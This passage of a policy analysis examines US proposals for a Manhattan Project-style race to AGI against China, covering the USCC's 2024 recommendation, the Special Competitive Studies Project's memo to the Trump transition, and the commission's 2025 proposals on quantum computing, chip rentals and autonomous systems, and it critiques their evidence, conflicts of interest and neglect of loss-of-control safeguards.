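Helberg made the most direct claim about China, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was "critical that we take them extremely seriously." He did not say what he based this on, and Lovely found no evidence for the claim in the report, which shows that China wants to lead in AI generally.

Helberg also argued from history that countries that are "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. This is plausible, but exploiting a technology is different from inventing it. A country can gain more by spreading AI through its factories and armed forces than by reaching AGI first, so the argument supports a program for adopting AI at least as well as it supports a race to build AGI.

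He also called energy infrastructure a major bottleneck in training large models and suggested faster permits for data centers, according to Tong in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The commissioners' proposal would do little about this bottleneck. A DX order could speed up the delivery of electrical transformers, but the Energy Department handles priorities for energy supplies under a separate system, and neither system issues building permits.

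Tong reported that Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI systems to the American military. Contracts for AI companies "and others" could well include Palantir, so he had a possible conflict of interest when he promoted the program. That possibility does not prove he acted for the company's benefit. Eleven other commissioners voted for the report, and Kuiken, who says he introduced the idea, had come from a job in the Senate.

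Kuiken based his case on first-mover advantage. Around the time of the release, he said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would "find itself at a perpetual strategic disadvantage," The Washington Times reported. The first Manhattan Project doesn't support the word "perpetual," because China had built an atomic bomb by 1964, as the USCC's chapter recounts. AGI might be different if it could improve itself faster than rivals could catch up, but Kuiken did not make that argument in these remarks.

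Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, explained the proposal to Axios in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a powerful model. Asked what the project would involve, Kuiken said it would have to use contracts with AI companies and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch." That explains why the proposal's text is so short, and it means Congress would be approving the goal before anyone had designed the program.

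Axios then asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. Most Americans would probably share that preference, but it doesn't address the question, because which government paid for the system matters much less if nobody can control it. Kuiken accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said that "we're gonna have to confront those issues," but he left that discussion for later and named no step the program should take to reduce the risk.

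Schriver was open to regulation but did not make it a condition of the race to AGI. When asked whether the race called for more regulation, he said he thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic to regulations" in this field. He said he would worry more if the country were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

On DeepSeek, Kuiken said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. In May he went further, telling an audience at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that China's best work was probably "behind the curtain" and that "we should assume that at all times." Some caution of this kind is sensible, since governments do hide military research. But always making this assumption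 leaves evidence almost irrelevant, because people can take a strong Chinese model as proof that China is catching up and a weak one as a sign only that the better models are hidden.

At the same event he dismissed the worry that the program would start something like a nuclear arms race, saying "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space." Even if he was right, a large government program could make the race faster and harder to stop.

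### Manhattan or Apollo

Kuiken defended the historical comparison by telling Axios that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project "were all contracts with industry." Companies did much of the work in both, but they differed in ways that matter for AGI, and the commissioners left most of those choices open.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo program | 2024 recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | US Army | NASA, a civilian agency | Not specified |
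| Secrecy | Secret until the United States bombed Hiroshima | Largely public, with the first landing on live television | Not specified |
| Ownership | Government owned the main plants and the bombs | Government owned the spacecraft that companies built | Contracts with companies; owner of the AGI not specified |
| Purpose | Build an atomic bomb, at first for fear that Germany would do so | Land people on the Moon and bring them home safely, ahead of the Soviet Union | Race to AGI and acquire it |

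Kuiken's comparison is weakest on ownership. In both earlier programs, the companies worked on something the government would own. The AI companies already own their models, data and research, and sell access to the public. Kuiken said he wanted the American government to have AGI, but under an ordinary service contract the company would keep the system and the government would be one of its customers. The commissioners wrote of "acquiring" a capability without saying whether that meant buying access, owning the model or taking over the work.

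Ball also asked whether the many foreign citizens at American AI companies could work on the project, and whether the military would release AGI to the public or keep it for the government and selected partners. A program modeled on the Manhattan Project would probably exclude many of those researchers and keep the system secret. One modeled on Apollo could keep more of them and let outsiders see more of the work, but China would also have more to learn from.

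The recommendation's purpose is much closer to that of the Manhattan Project than to that of Apollo. The commissioners wanted to acquire a powerful capability before a rival did, and they gave the secretary of defense the job of removing obstacles. The contracting arrangements look more like a very large government purchase from private companies than like either program. The recommendation also has no safety condition like the one in Apollo's goal, which President John F. Kennedy announced in 1961 as landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth.

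## The Special Competitive Studies Project and its AGI memo

In January 2025, two months after USCC asked Congress for an AGI program, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) gave Donald Trump's transition team a six-page plan for several AGI programs. SCSP had called for a national effort on AGI six months before USCC did. It also answered questions that USCC left open, such as where to put the computers and who should be in charge.

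### From a public commission to a family foundation

The project was Henry Kissinger's idea. In the 1950s, before he became secretary of state, he had led the Special Studies Project, for which Nelson Rockefeller gathered prominent thinkers to work on American Cold War strategy. AI Today (2025) recounts that Kissinger suggested reviving the model for AI and the threat from China, and that Schmidt agreed and brought the team he had led at NSCAI.

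Yll Bajraktari, NSCAI's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. The commission's spokesperson, Tara Rigler, took the same job at SCSP and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that more of the commission's staff were joining SCSP. Schmidt committed his own money through a family fund. In its launch announcement, SCSP described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another private foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. American tax law lets private foundations publish research and advise lawmakers who ask for help, but heavily taxes their spending on lobbying for particular bills. That helps explain why SCSP works mainly through reports, memos and testimony.

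Because SCSP is private, it is also exempt from the open-government laws that EPIC used against NSCAI, so it can hold closed meetings and withhold its drafts. This matters because its leaders had business interests in AI. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schmidt headed the list of investors in Rebellion Defense, an AI startup reportedly worth $1 billion. Robert Work and another board member, the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, advised an AI contractor called SparkCognition Government Services. Rigler said that lawyers would closely monitor all potential conflicts of interest, but outsiders cannot verify this.

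SCSP kept the commission's agenda alive, with the same people making the same requests and the commission's former chair funding the work. In 2023, Bajraktari told a Senate forum on AI that SCSP was "carrying forward the mission and work" of NSCAI (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). He asked for $32 billion for non-defense AI research, a national computing resource for researchers and students, and a White House technology council chaired by the vice president, all of which NSCAI had recommended. He also thanked several of the senators he was addressing for helping to pass other NSCAI recommendations.

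Bajraktari also wanted existing agencies to focus regulation on the uses of AI with the largest consequences for society, good or bad. He wrote that in the longer term "a centralized authority could regulate AI issues that cut across sectors." His statement contains nothing about AGI.

### How AGI entered SCSP's program

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) published its first main report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. SCSP set out to build a national strategy around technology and to improve the American position by 2025. The report described a scenario in which the United States lost to China. China would capture the trillions of dollars that the next technologies generate, its digital infrastructure would span the globe, and the American military would lose its technical edge. SCSP's summary of that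 scenario two years later did not include AGI. The danger was still the one NSCAI had described, a gradual loss across many industries.

The Special Competitive Studies Project took up AGI in its next major report, *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), which it released on May 29, 2024 with a message of "strategic confidence." The staff modeled the report on NSC-68, the top secret 1950 paper that laid out the American strategy of containing the Soviet Union. They quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson's explanation that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision the president could carry out. This is a candid choice of model, since Acheson was describing a document meant to move officials, and readers of the report should expect advocacy.

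The staff described the steps toward AGI. Developers were already building agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. Agents need some combination of longer memory, the ability to plan, and access to tools such as web browsers and programming software. Models were also becoming able to process far more material at once, so a user could give one an entire grammar book and have it translate from English into a language it had barely seen. SCSP expected that scale, several kinds of data, and practice in the real world might together produce a model with general abilities in "virtually all tasks," drawing on more knowledge than all of humanity has.

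The staff wrote that some people would call that AGI, and cited a 2023 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. They added elsewhere that the exact definition was still evolving. Their definition was more modest than USCC's, since it did not require the system to beat the sharpest human minds at every task, but it gave Congress no better way to tell when the country had achieved AGI.

SCSP wrote, without citing a source, that other nations "will undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve" AGI. A little later, the staff cited China's 2017 AI plan and took from it the phrase "commanding heights" of technology. Like NSCAI's evidence, the plan shows an ambition to lead in AI generally.

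The staff then concluded that, because rivals wanted to get ahead, "it is imperative that the AGI narrative does not predominantly focus on the risks." No sentence in SCSP's reports better supports the charge that these groups put winning above safety. The word "predominantly" leaves some room for risk, and in the preceding sentence the staff asked that America's response to AGI respect its laws and ethics. Still, the reasoning is poor. Chinese ambition may be a reason to move quickly, but it does not change how dangerous the technology is, and officials who hear less about a danger are less likely to pay for protection against it.

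The staff did name some risks. They warned that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer update, monitor or withdraw it if problems emerge. They noted that programmable biology could make bioweapons easier to build. In a footnote, they wrote that the consequences "could be catastrophic" if interactions between agents from different makers become unstable. That comes close to loss of control, since nobody would have intended the harm. The only protection they mentioned was that terms of service and licensing agreements would probably forbid such contact at first, which would let a company sue over a breach but would not stop the agents from interacting.

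What they proposed for AGI in 2024 was a planning exercise. In the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagine the Endless Frontier*, the chapter on innovation, they called for a task force of people from Congress, the executive branch, industry, universities and civil society. It would have four jobs:

1. Assess where the United States and its adversaries stand, and what hardware, data and software AGI would require.
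2. Prepare workers, schools and society for the effects.
3. Propose policies for developing and using AGI that guard against misuse and reduce other risks.
4. Set up joint research and common standards with allies.

This order of work was sensible because the task force would find out what AGI requires before anyone committed money to building it. For the other technologies in the chapter, such as fusion energy and hybrid computing, the staff proposed "moonshots," national programs with an ambitious goal and one accountable manager. They did mention the Manhattan Project when writing about AGI, but as one example of national mobilization alongside the internet and the COVID-19 vaccines. There is no sign the commissioners took their idea from SCSP, and Kuiken says it was his.

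### What the memo proposes

By January 2025 the focus had shifted from planning to building. Bajraktari opened the Special Competitive Studies Project's series of memos to the new administration with a cover letter, *Seizing the Tech Future*. He wrote that the overarching goal was to put America "firmly on the path to win" the competition in AI, and asked whether the country was ready for AGI's effects on both society and geopolitics. The project's memo on the subject, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, covers only geopolitics and does not discuss workers or schools, which the task force would have studied.

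The staff recommended a series of parallel moonshots "dedicated to acquiring AGI platforms and applications for national security purposes." Running several at once would raise the odds that one succeeds. The Manhattan Project offers some support for this. Its engineers pursued several ways of making bomb material simultaneously because nobody knew which would work. SCSP argued that this approach would be affordable because AGI "is not a pure hardware game." The memo contains no cost estimate, however, and parallel programs would bid against each other for the same chips and researchers.

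One of the projects the staff wanted was a "world-class AGI cluster," a very large group of linked AI computers, on a military installation in the Washington region. A general would lead it and the president's "AI Czar" would oversee it. They argued that the government would have AGI close at hand for its own uses, and that the military could build faster because permits are quicker to get on a base. USCC's proposal barely addressed the practical problem of building quickly.

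SCSP compared the arrangement to Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Generals handled much of the logistics, and the government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. But the companies had to run clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration had to authorize each vaccine before the public could receive it. SCSP's staff included a general in their plan but no regulator, and nobody has to show that a system is safe before the government switches it on.

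For the first six months, a steering committee of technologists and scientists would report directly to the president and move the country toward "multiple Manhattan-styled programs." The precedent is the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose members helped start the work on radar and the atomic bomb. For the longer term, the staff wanted a "small elite team" of strategists under the vice president to work full-time on AGI and related technologies such as energy and data centers. This team is a smaller version of the technology council that NSCAI proposed in 2021, without the cabinet members.

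The money would come from new funding vehicles and a national infrastructure bank. The funding vehicles would "completely support" the programs, along with AI for agencies outside the Pentagon. The bank would offer low-interest loans, loan guarantees and equity investments for large AGI projects. With a guarantee, a private lender provides the money and the government promises to repay it if the borrower cannot, so the budget looks small until a project fails. With equity, the public owns part of the project and shares in any profit. USCC wanted the government to be a large and reliable customer, while SCSP would also have made it a lender and part owner, which begins to answer the question of who owns the result. On ownership, the memo otherwise only tells officials to "clarify" the roles of government and business, under the heading "The Nationalization Issue."

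SCSP also published the text online as *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* and promoted it in a podcast episode with one of its senior advisers, *AGI with PJ Maykish*. The episode notes add the Apollo program to the list of models. These programs differed in how secret they were and in who owned the result. Under Warp Speed, for example, the companies kept their patents. An official who wanted to follow SCSP's advice would still have to choose among the models.

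### Checking the notes

The memo has 26 notes, many more than USCC's recommendation, so readers can check its evidence. Twenty-two are for the background on China and the United States, and these vary a great deal in quality. The recommendations have only four, which cite a history of the 1940 committee, two of SCSP's own papers on research funding (in a single note), a 1984 directive on information security, and NSCAI's final report.

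The memo's urgency depends on the claim that people expect "the next level of AGI" in 2025. For the idea of levels, SCSP cited a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They ranked general AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform, from "emerging" through "competent," "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman," and rated the ChatGPT of the time "emerging." The next level on that scale is "competent," a system at least as good as the median skilled adult at most mental tasks. This is a large step, but well short of the system that USCC had defined.

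SCSP cited two sources for the date. One is Altman's blog post *Reflections*, from January 2025. Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025. He did not promise any level of AGI that year, and his company was raising enormous sums on the expectation that AGI was near. The other is *The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming*, an article that Bajraktari had published in *Foreign Policy* the previous September. Bajraktari is SCSP's own chief executive, so his article is not an independent source. Altman may have turned out to be a good judge of his own technology, but two people with a stake in the matter are thin support for a federal program on this scale.

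SCSP's staff reported in the memo that DeepSeek's V3 model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and a recent version of Meta's Llama. They took the comparison from a news article that relied mainly on DeepSeek's own tests. GPT-4o was also no longer OpenAI's strongest model, because the company had released o1, which was better at reasoning, the month before. Still, V3 was an important result, and SCSP was right to notice it before most of Washington did. It showed that China was close behind, which is consistent with the memo's statement elsewhere that the United States "leads for now" in the performance of frontier models.

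In 2023, private AI investment in the United States was almost nine times China's, and Americans founded 897 new AI companies. The staff wrote that American output of patents and publications "could start to slip," but gave no numbers for either country.

SCSP wrote that China has "at least two national programs with the open ambition to achieve AGI," and named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. This is better evidence than USCC offered, because the second institute has the goal in its name. But the memo's notes cite only the institutes' own websites. The notes include no budget, staff numbers or order from the leadership, so a reader cannot tell whether these are part of a state drive for AGI or just two research institutes with ambitious mission statements.

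The staff next wrote that Xi Jinping's "statements highlight the need for China to lead the world in AI by 2030." Their note cites a translation of the 2017 plan, which is not a statement by Xi because the State Council issued it. The plan's goal for 2030 is leadership in AI, and the staff had moved from AI to AGI without saying so. A more careful version would have said that China's government wants to lead in AI and that two institutes in Beijing want to build AGI.

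SCSP compares US and Chinese infrastructure mainly by electricity generation. In 2022, China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours and the United States about 4,439. The staff concluded that China has "greater capacity for sustained high-load computational tasks."

The figures cover all uses of electricity, including steel mills and air conditioning. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it generated only about half as much per person. A very large data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 0.2 percent of the American total. A lack of spare power at the site and the wait for a grid connection delay new data centers. SCSP could have made a stronger case by showing how much generating capacity each country was adding and how much of it was available to new customers.

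The other infrastructure figures have limits too.

| Measure | What SCSP reported | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5G networks | China had over 3 million base stations by mid-2023 | Base stations bring AI services to phones, but data centers exchange data mainly over fiber |
| Chip subsidies | China had pledged well over $100 billion, at least double the federal sum in the United States | The source dates from 2020, two years before the CHIPS and Science Act, and a trade group for American chipmakers helped write it |
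| Large data centers | Half of the world's total are in the United States | The title of the source refers to half of the capacity, which need not mean half of the buildings |
| Chip sales | American firms had nearly half of global sales | Sales by American firms include chips that factories in Taiwan made for them |
| Cloud services | Three American firms had over 60 percent of the market in mid-2023 | Most of this business is ordinary computing, not AI training |

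The link in the note on data centers ends with a tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it gives users, so somebody at SCSP probably found the source by asking the chatbot. That is fine if a person then reads the source, but the mix-up between capacity and buildings suggests that nobody read it very closely.

The larger problem is that the evidence doesn't match the staff's claim, at the start of the comparison, that China was "more organized to pursue AGI in terms of national ambition, adoption, and infrastructure." On infrastructure, they called the picture "mixed and competitive," with the United States ahead in chips, the best data centers and cloud computing. On adoption, they gave no figures for how many Chinese or American firms use AI. Their evidence on ambition was two websites and the 2017 plan.

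### Options to attack and rules to deny

In the third part of the memo, which has no counterpart in USCC's recommendation, SCSP wanted the National Security Council to give the president options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay AGI systems that are weaponized against the United States." The staff gave three examples: platforms for biological weapons, autonomous cyberattack systems, and autonomous propaganda aimed at Americans by rival nations. They reasoned from the history of cyber warfare, where they thought the government had organized too late.

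Preparing options is ordinary military planning, and a president facing an AI-run attack on hospitals would want some. But the idea raises problems that the staff did not discuss. They did not define "weaponized," and the same general-purpose system can write both propaganda and tax software. It is unclear whether a Chinese model would count once an intelligence agency had used it, or only during an attack. Destroying a data center also doesn't destroy the model if its owners have kept a copy elsewhere, so an attack might only delay its use.

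Chinese planners can reason the same way. To them, an AGI cluster on an American base, under a general and "for national security purposes," would look very much like a weaponized system. SCSP's two proposals therefore work against each other, since the first would build an obvious target and the second would help establish that such targets are legitimate. The memo recommends mandatory cybersecurity standards to protect AGI from theft and sabotage, but it does not address how to keep an exchange of sabotage from growing into a war. NSCAI had devoted much of a chapter to such escalation. By 2024 SCSP was already writing that "the constant red-teaming of risks of escalation is counterproductive," meaning that officials spent too much time imagining how a confrontation might get out of hand.

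The defensive proposals are more conventional, but they fill a gap that the USCC left. The staff wanted the agencies that try to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons to cover AGI too. They also called for strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data, tighter security at universities and laboratories, and rules to protect model weights.

It is less clear how well the methods would transfer. Inspectors can track uranium and nerve agents because they are physical, scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips are somewhat similar, but weights and source code are files, which a thief can copy without removing the originals and a developer can quickly publish worldwide. The staff saw the difficulty with published models and wrote that the country "needs a simple position" on them, but did not suggest one.

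The SCSP staff called for international cooperation through shared information, joint research, and norms and standards "to mitigate global risks," but they named no partners, forum or risks. In 2024 SCSP had wanted to do this kind of work with allies, and the memo's emphasis on denying technology to adversaries suggests that the staff still had allies in mind. NSCAI, which had many of the same people, had proposed two separate channels for talks with China, but the memo does not propose any talks with China.

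### The risk that disappeared

All the dangers the memo describes come from people. Rivals might steal American AGI, use their own AGI as a weapon, or turn open models against the United States. SCSP recommends measures against each. These are real forms of misuse, and the memo's attention to theft is a clear improvement on USCC's text.

The six-page memo does not mention loss of control. The staff proposed no tests of a system's behavior, no limits on what it may do by itself, no means of shutting it down and no point at which anyone should stop and check it. The only mention of anyone aiming to make AGI controllable is a description of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the staff wrote "is dedicated to building safe and controllable AGI systems." They included it to show that China is ahead in ambition.

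Six pages for a busy transition team cannot cover everything, but the staff included 5G masts and enforcement against corporate theft, so the omission of testing reflects their priorities. An institution in a race has reasons to cut tests short, even if a program under a general would do some testing without being told to. That is why NSCAI gave testing its own chapter.

SCSP had also said more about safeguards before the memo. In 2023 Bajraktari could imagine a central regulator for AI. In May 2024 his staff called for a task force that would include civil society and whose work would include policies against misuse and other risks. They also warned that interacting agents might cause a catastrophe. The January 2025 memo omitted the regulator, the task force and the warning about agents, and in the same months SCSP had come to believe that AGI was closer. The difference in audience may explain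 part of the omission. Bajraktari had written to a Senate forum that was considering regulation, while the memo went to a president-elect who had promised to repeal his predecessor's order on AI.

### After January 2025

The clearest later change came from Schmidt himself, who in March 2025 published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), the paper argues that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage by its rivals, including attacks on data centers.

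That argument is hard to reconcile with SCSP's memo, issued two months earlier while Schmidt was chair, which aimed to "secure dominance for the next century." Both documents state that countries may attack each other's AI systems. Schmidt and his co-authors treated this as a reason against a bid for monopoly, while SCSP's staff treated it as a capability to acquire. But Schmidt was writing for himself, so the paper is evidence that his own argument changed, not that SCSP's position did.

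The later output of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) looks more practical. In June 2026 its home page featured 2025 reports on AI in espionage, lessons from modern wars and competition in electric vehicles, along with a tracker of the technology race between the United States and China. These subjects concern the use of technology that exists or soon will. SCSP may have lost interest in AGI moonshots, but it is equally possible that its staff still want them and have moved on to other work for now. SCSP still framed competition with China in terms of a "decisive decade".

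### Who promoted the race

SCSP is one of many groups that told Washington it was in a race with China. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a forthcoming paper by its author and three colleagues, traces how companies, investors and foundations spread the idea. The article acknowledges that some of them sincerely believed it, but mainly argues that the idea also served their interests and misrepresents what China is trying to do.

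American technology and defense circles took notice of China's AI plan in 2017. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." The Manhattan Project comparison that USCC made in 2024 was therefore already in use seven years earlier.

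Companies then used the race to argue against restrictions and for more military spending on AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won contracts from it. Palantir's was worth up to $10 billion, and Scale's, in 2022, was worth $249 million. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Two months later he and Schmidt co-authored the paper against a race for monopoly.

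Transformer reports that some officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give permanent dominance to whoever reached it first. According to the article, a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations "appear to have shaped" this thinking. It names Schmidt and SCSP, as well as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND, two research organizations that received money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that concentrates on catastrophic risks, also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Jason Matheny, who worked at NSCAI, went on to work at the White House, and *Wired* counted him among the officials behind the 2022 limits on chip exports to China.

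Under Trump, a different group gained influence, with ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. One member, Jacob Helberg, had promoted USCC's AGI proposal and became an under secretary of state. Several of these officials doubted that AGI was close. For them, winning meant that the rest of the world would run on American chips and software. The race also became an argument against regulation. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI."

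Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the center that employs the article's author. If anything, this makes the passages on the foundation more credible, because the author had a reason to leave them out.

Supporters of the race defend it as a safety policy because they think American rules would be better than Chinese ones. Responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for cooperation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard. This argument would be more persuasive if the groups calling for a race had also proposed the rules.

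The article makes a stronger case about motive than about effect. It documents contracts, investments, jobs and advertisements that readers should know about when a company that sells AI to the Pentagon warns about China. Showing that these connections changed a decision is harder. The account of Biden's policy mentions SCSP only once and cites no meeting or document that shows what its staff persuaded anybody to do. The people involved also wanted opposite policies. Anthropic argued for tighter limits on chip exports to China and Nvidia fought them, yet both said their policy was how America would win. Since both sides of a dispute worth billions of dollars could use the race story, it can't have belonged to either.

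Schmidt had money in defense AI, but he may still have been right about China. SCSP's memo is weak because its evidence is thin, and it would be just as weak if a charity with no investments had written it.

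## The US-China Commission after 2024 and the fate of its proposal

On November 18, 2025, a year after asking Congress for a crash program to reach AGI, the US-China Commission published a new list of recommendations that did not repeat the request. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items, and five of the public ones mention AI. None of them mentions AGI, a Manhattan Project or a DX rating.

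The proposal may have moved to a classified annex. The eighth item only refers readers to that annex for a recommendation "relating to U.S.-China advanced technology competition," which the commissioners counted among their ten priorities. That description could cover AGI, but also chips, quantum computers or a plan for spying on Chinese laboratories.

The commissioners may also have thought their 2024 request still stood and seen no need to repeat it. Kuiken was still promoting the program in May 2025. But in the same 2025 list, when they asked for tighter screening of foreign investment, they reminded Congress that they had made similar recommendations in 2017 and 2023. They gave no such reminder about AGI, so they most likely dropped the request, at least in public.

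The 2024 text remains in the commission's online archive, USCC's *Recommendations*, which still has the word "usurp" that early press reports quoted.

### Quantum First

The 2025 proposal that most resembles the AGI program is about quantum computers, which can do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. The commissioners asked Congress to set a national goal, called "Quantum First," of giving the United States a computing advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. Congress would pay for laboratories, training and a new institute for quantum software. As with AGI, the commissioners named no sum and asked only for "significant funding."

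Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) presented the initiative as a way to stay ahead in AI as well. The commissioners encouraged that reading when they wrote that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" would control the encryption of the digital economy and gain a "likely persistent" advantage in intelligence and targeting. But the measures they listed are all for quantum technology.

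The claim of a first-mover advantage is easier to defend for quantum computing than for AGI. Much of the world's encryption is safe only because ordinary computers would take far too long to solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding the factors of a very large number. A big enough quantum computer could solve them, and a government that secretly had one could read encrypted messages it had recorded years earlier. The commissioners' warning of "irreversible strategic consequences" is accurate for stolen secrets, because a secret can't be taken back once a rival has read it.

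The quantum race also has a clearer finish line, since a machine either breaks a given code or it doesn't. Even in the country that comes second, governments and companies can protect themselves by switching to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and the commissioners wanted to fund that encryption too. The switch would not protect messages that China has already recorded, but it would greatly reduce the value of getting there first. The 2024 recommendation included no comparable defense for a country that lost the race to AGI.

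The evidence about China is no better than before. The commissioners wrote that, for the purposes of the recommendation, they presume that China is racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding its most advanced work. Stating this openly as an assumption is more candid than Helberg's flat statement in 2024 that China was racing toward AGI, but it is still the assumption that Kuiken had recommended making "at all times."

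### Chips for rent

The 2025 commissioners also wanted to change how American companies supply advanced chips to China. Under their proposal, companies would no longer sell the most powerful chips that are still legal to export. They would rent out access to them:

1. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets a performance threshold and adjusts it as technology improves.
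2. Chips above the threshold stay in data centers, and Chinese customers use them over the internet.
3. The cloud company checks who its customers are.
4. It reports customers who try to get around the licensing rules, or who seem to be using the chips for military work or espionage.

The reasoning is that a seller loses control of a chip once it ships, while a cloud company can cut off a customer. The commissioners also wanted tracking technology on the controlled chips that companies do export, and rewards for whistleblowers who report smuggling.

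The proposal is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. A Chinese laboratory could rent American chips, train a model on them and take the weights back to China. Identity checks would show who the customer was, but training a general-purpose model is neither espionage nor obviously military. Anyone who believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently would want to deny its rival that computing power, or at least firmly limit training runs. Renting makes more sense in a long contest, where the aim is to earn money from Chinese customers while keeping some leverage over them.

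The commissioners proposed an "economic statecraft entity" to enforce all this. It would combine the Bureau of Industry and Security with the Treasury office that runs sanctions and two smaller offices from the State and Defense Departments. It would have its own law enforcement powers, direct access to intelligence, and a head who reports to the president or a single cabinet official. The commissioners acknowledged that the merger would probably take several years and asked Congress to strengthen the bureau in the meantime, whereas they had not considered who would carry out their AGI proposal or how long it would take.

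### Robots and drones

The fourteenth public recommendation in 2025 deals most directly with AI. It covers what the commissioners call autonomous systems, including humanoid robots, industrial automation and drones. They wanted a task force under the national security advisor to report to Congress within 180 days, and they proposed tasks for ten departments. The Pentagon would rapidly deploy these systems in logistics, reconnaissance and combat. Four civilian departments would speed up approvals for products such as autonomous vehicles and medical robots. Homeland Security would write mandatory cybersecurity standards, and the Labor Department would retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation.

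The State Department's part includes leading "allied coordination on autonomous weapons arms control." This is the recommendation's only request for restraint, and it involves allies but not China. In 2021, NSCAI had asked for restraint efforts involving both allies and China. The recommendation does not require developers to show that they can stop a system that acts against their intentions.

The commissioners justified the hurry by warning that without immediate action the United States would lose an advantage that "may prove impossible to recover." In a related proposal for a government-owned drone factory, they called for fielding new models within 12 to 24 months and asked the Pentagon to improve them through use instead of waiting for "flawless specifications." This is a reasonable way to build cheap drones, because engineers can learn from a crash and fix the next batch, but it would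 be a bad way to build AGI, whose first serious failure might be impossible to correct. The commissioners did not propose using the method for AGI, but they also did not say when it becomes unsafe.

### How the two loops work

The commission's staff then described a different kind of contest. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 working paper by Ngor Luong, a senior policy analyst at the commission, argued that Chinese companies and officials are pursuing AI leadership "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration." The paper is staff research and does not commit the commissioners, but it is the commission's most detailed published account of how China might win.

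The first loop is digital. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge little for access to their best products. Developers around the world build on the models, and their improvements make the models more useful, which attracts more developers. By March 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than of any other model family.

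The second loop runs through factories. Suppose a Chinese manufacturer installs a free model to guide its welding robots. The robots produce records of good and bad welds that exist nowhere on the internet. Engineers use those records to improve the model, which makes it worth installing in more factories. The Chinese government helps by treating data as a formal factor of production, like land or labor, and by letting companies list it as an asset on their balance sheets.

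Luong's main policy point is that American export controls mostly affect the digital loop, by limiting the chips that Chinese laboratories need to train frontier models. They affect the factory loop much less, because running a small open model takes far less computing power than training a large one. Even if Washington enforced its chip rules perfectly, China could still build up industrial data that American companies lack.

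She supported this with figures on what Chinese laboratories achieve with limited means. xAI's Grok 4, the largest American model in her comparison, took about 33 times as many calculations to train as Alibaba's largest model. Yet in January 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a widely used index of model capability, at about a quarter of the price. She put 2025 investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google at $350 billion or more, against less than $40 billion for the main Chinese cloud companies. In a footnote, she gave a much higher Bank of America estimate of China's total, $98 billion.

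Some of her evidence is now out of date. She wrote that making models bigger was yielding diminishing returns, and expected the four American companies to spend more than $400 billion in 2026. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that they planned to spend about $725 billion. She also used an index from the research group Epoch AI to show Chinese models closing the gap. On that index, the best American score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about as fast as in the preceding years. Returns per dollar may well be shrinking, as she argued, but American companies kept spending and their models continued to improve.

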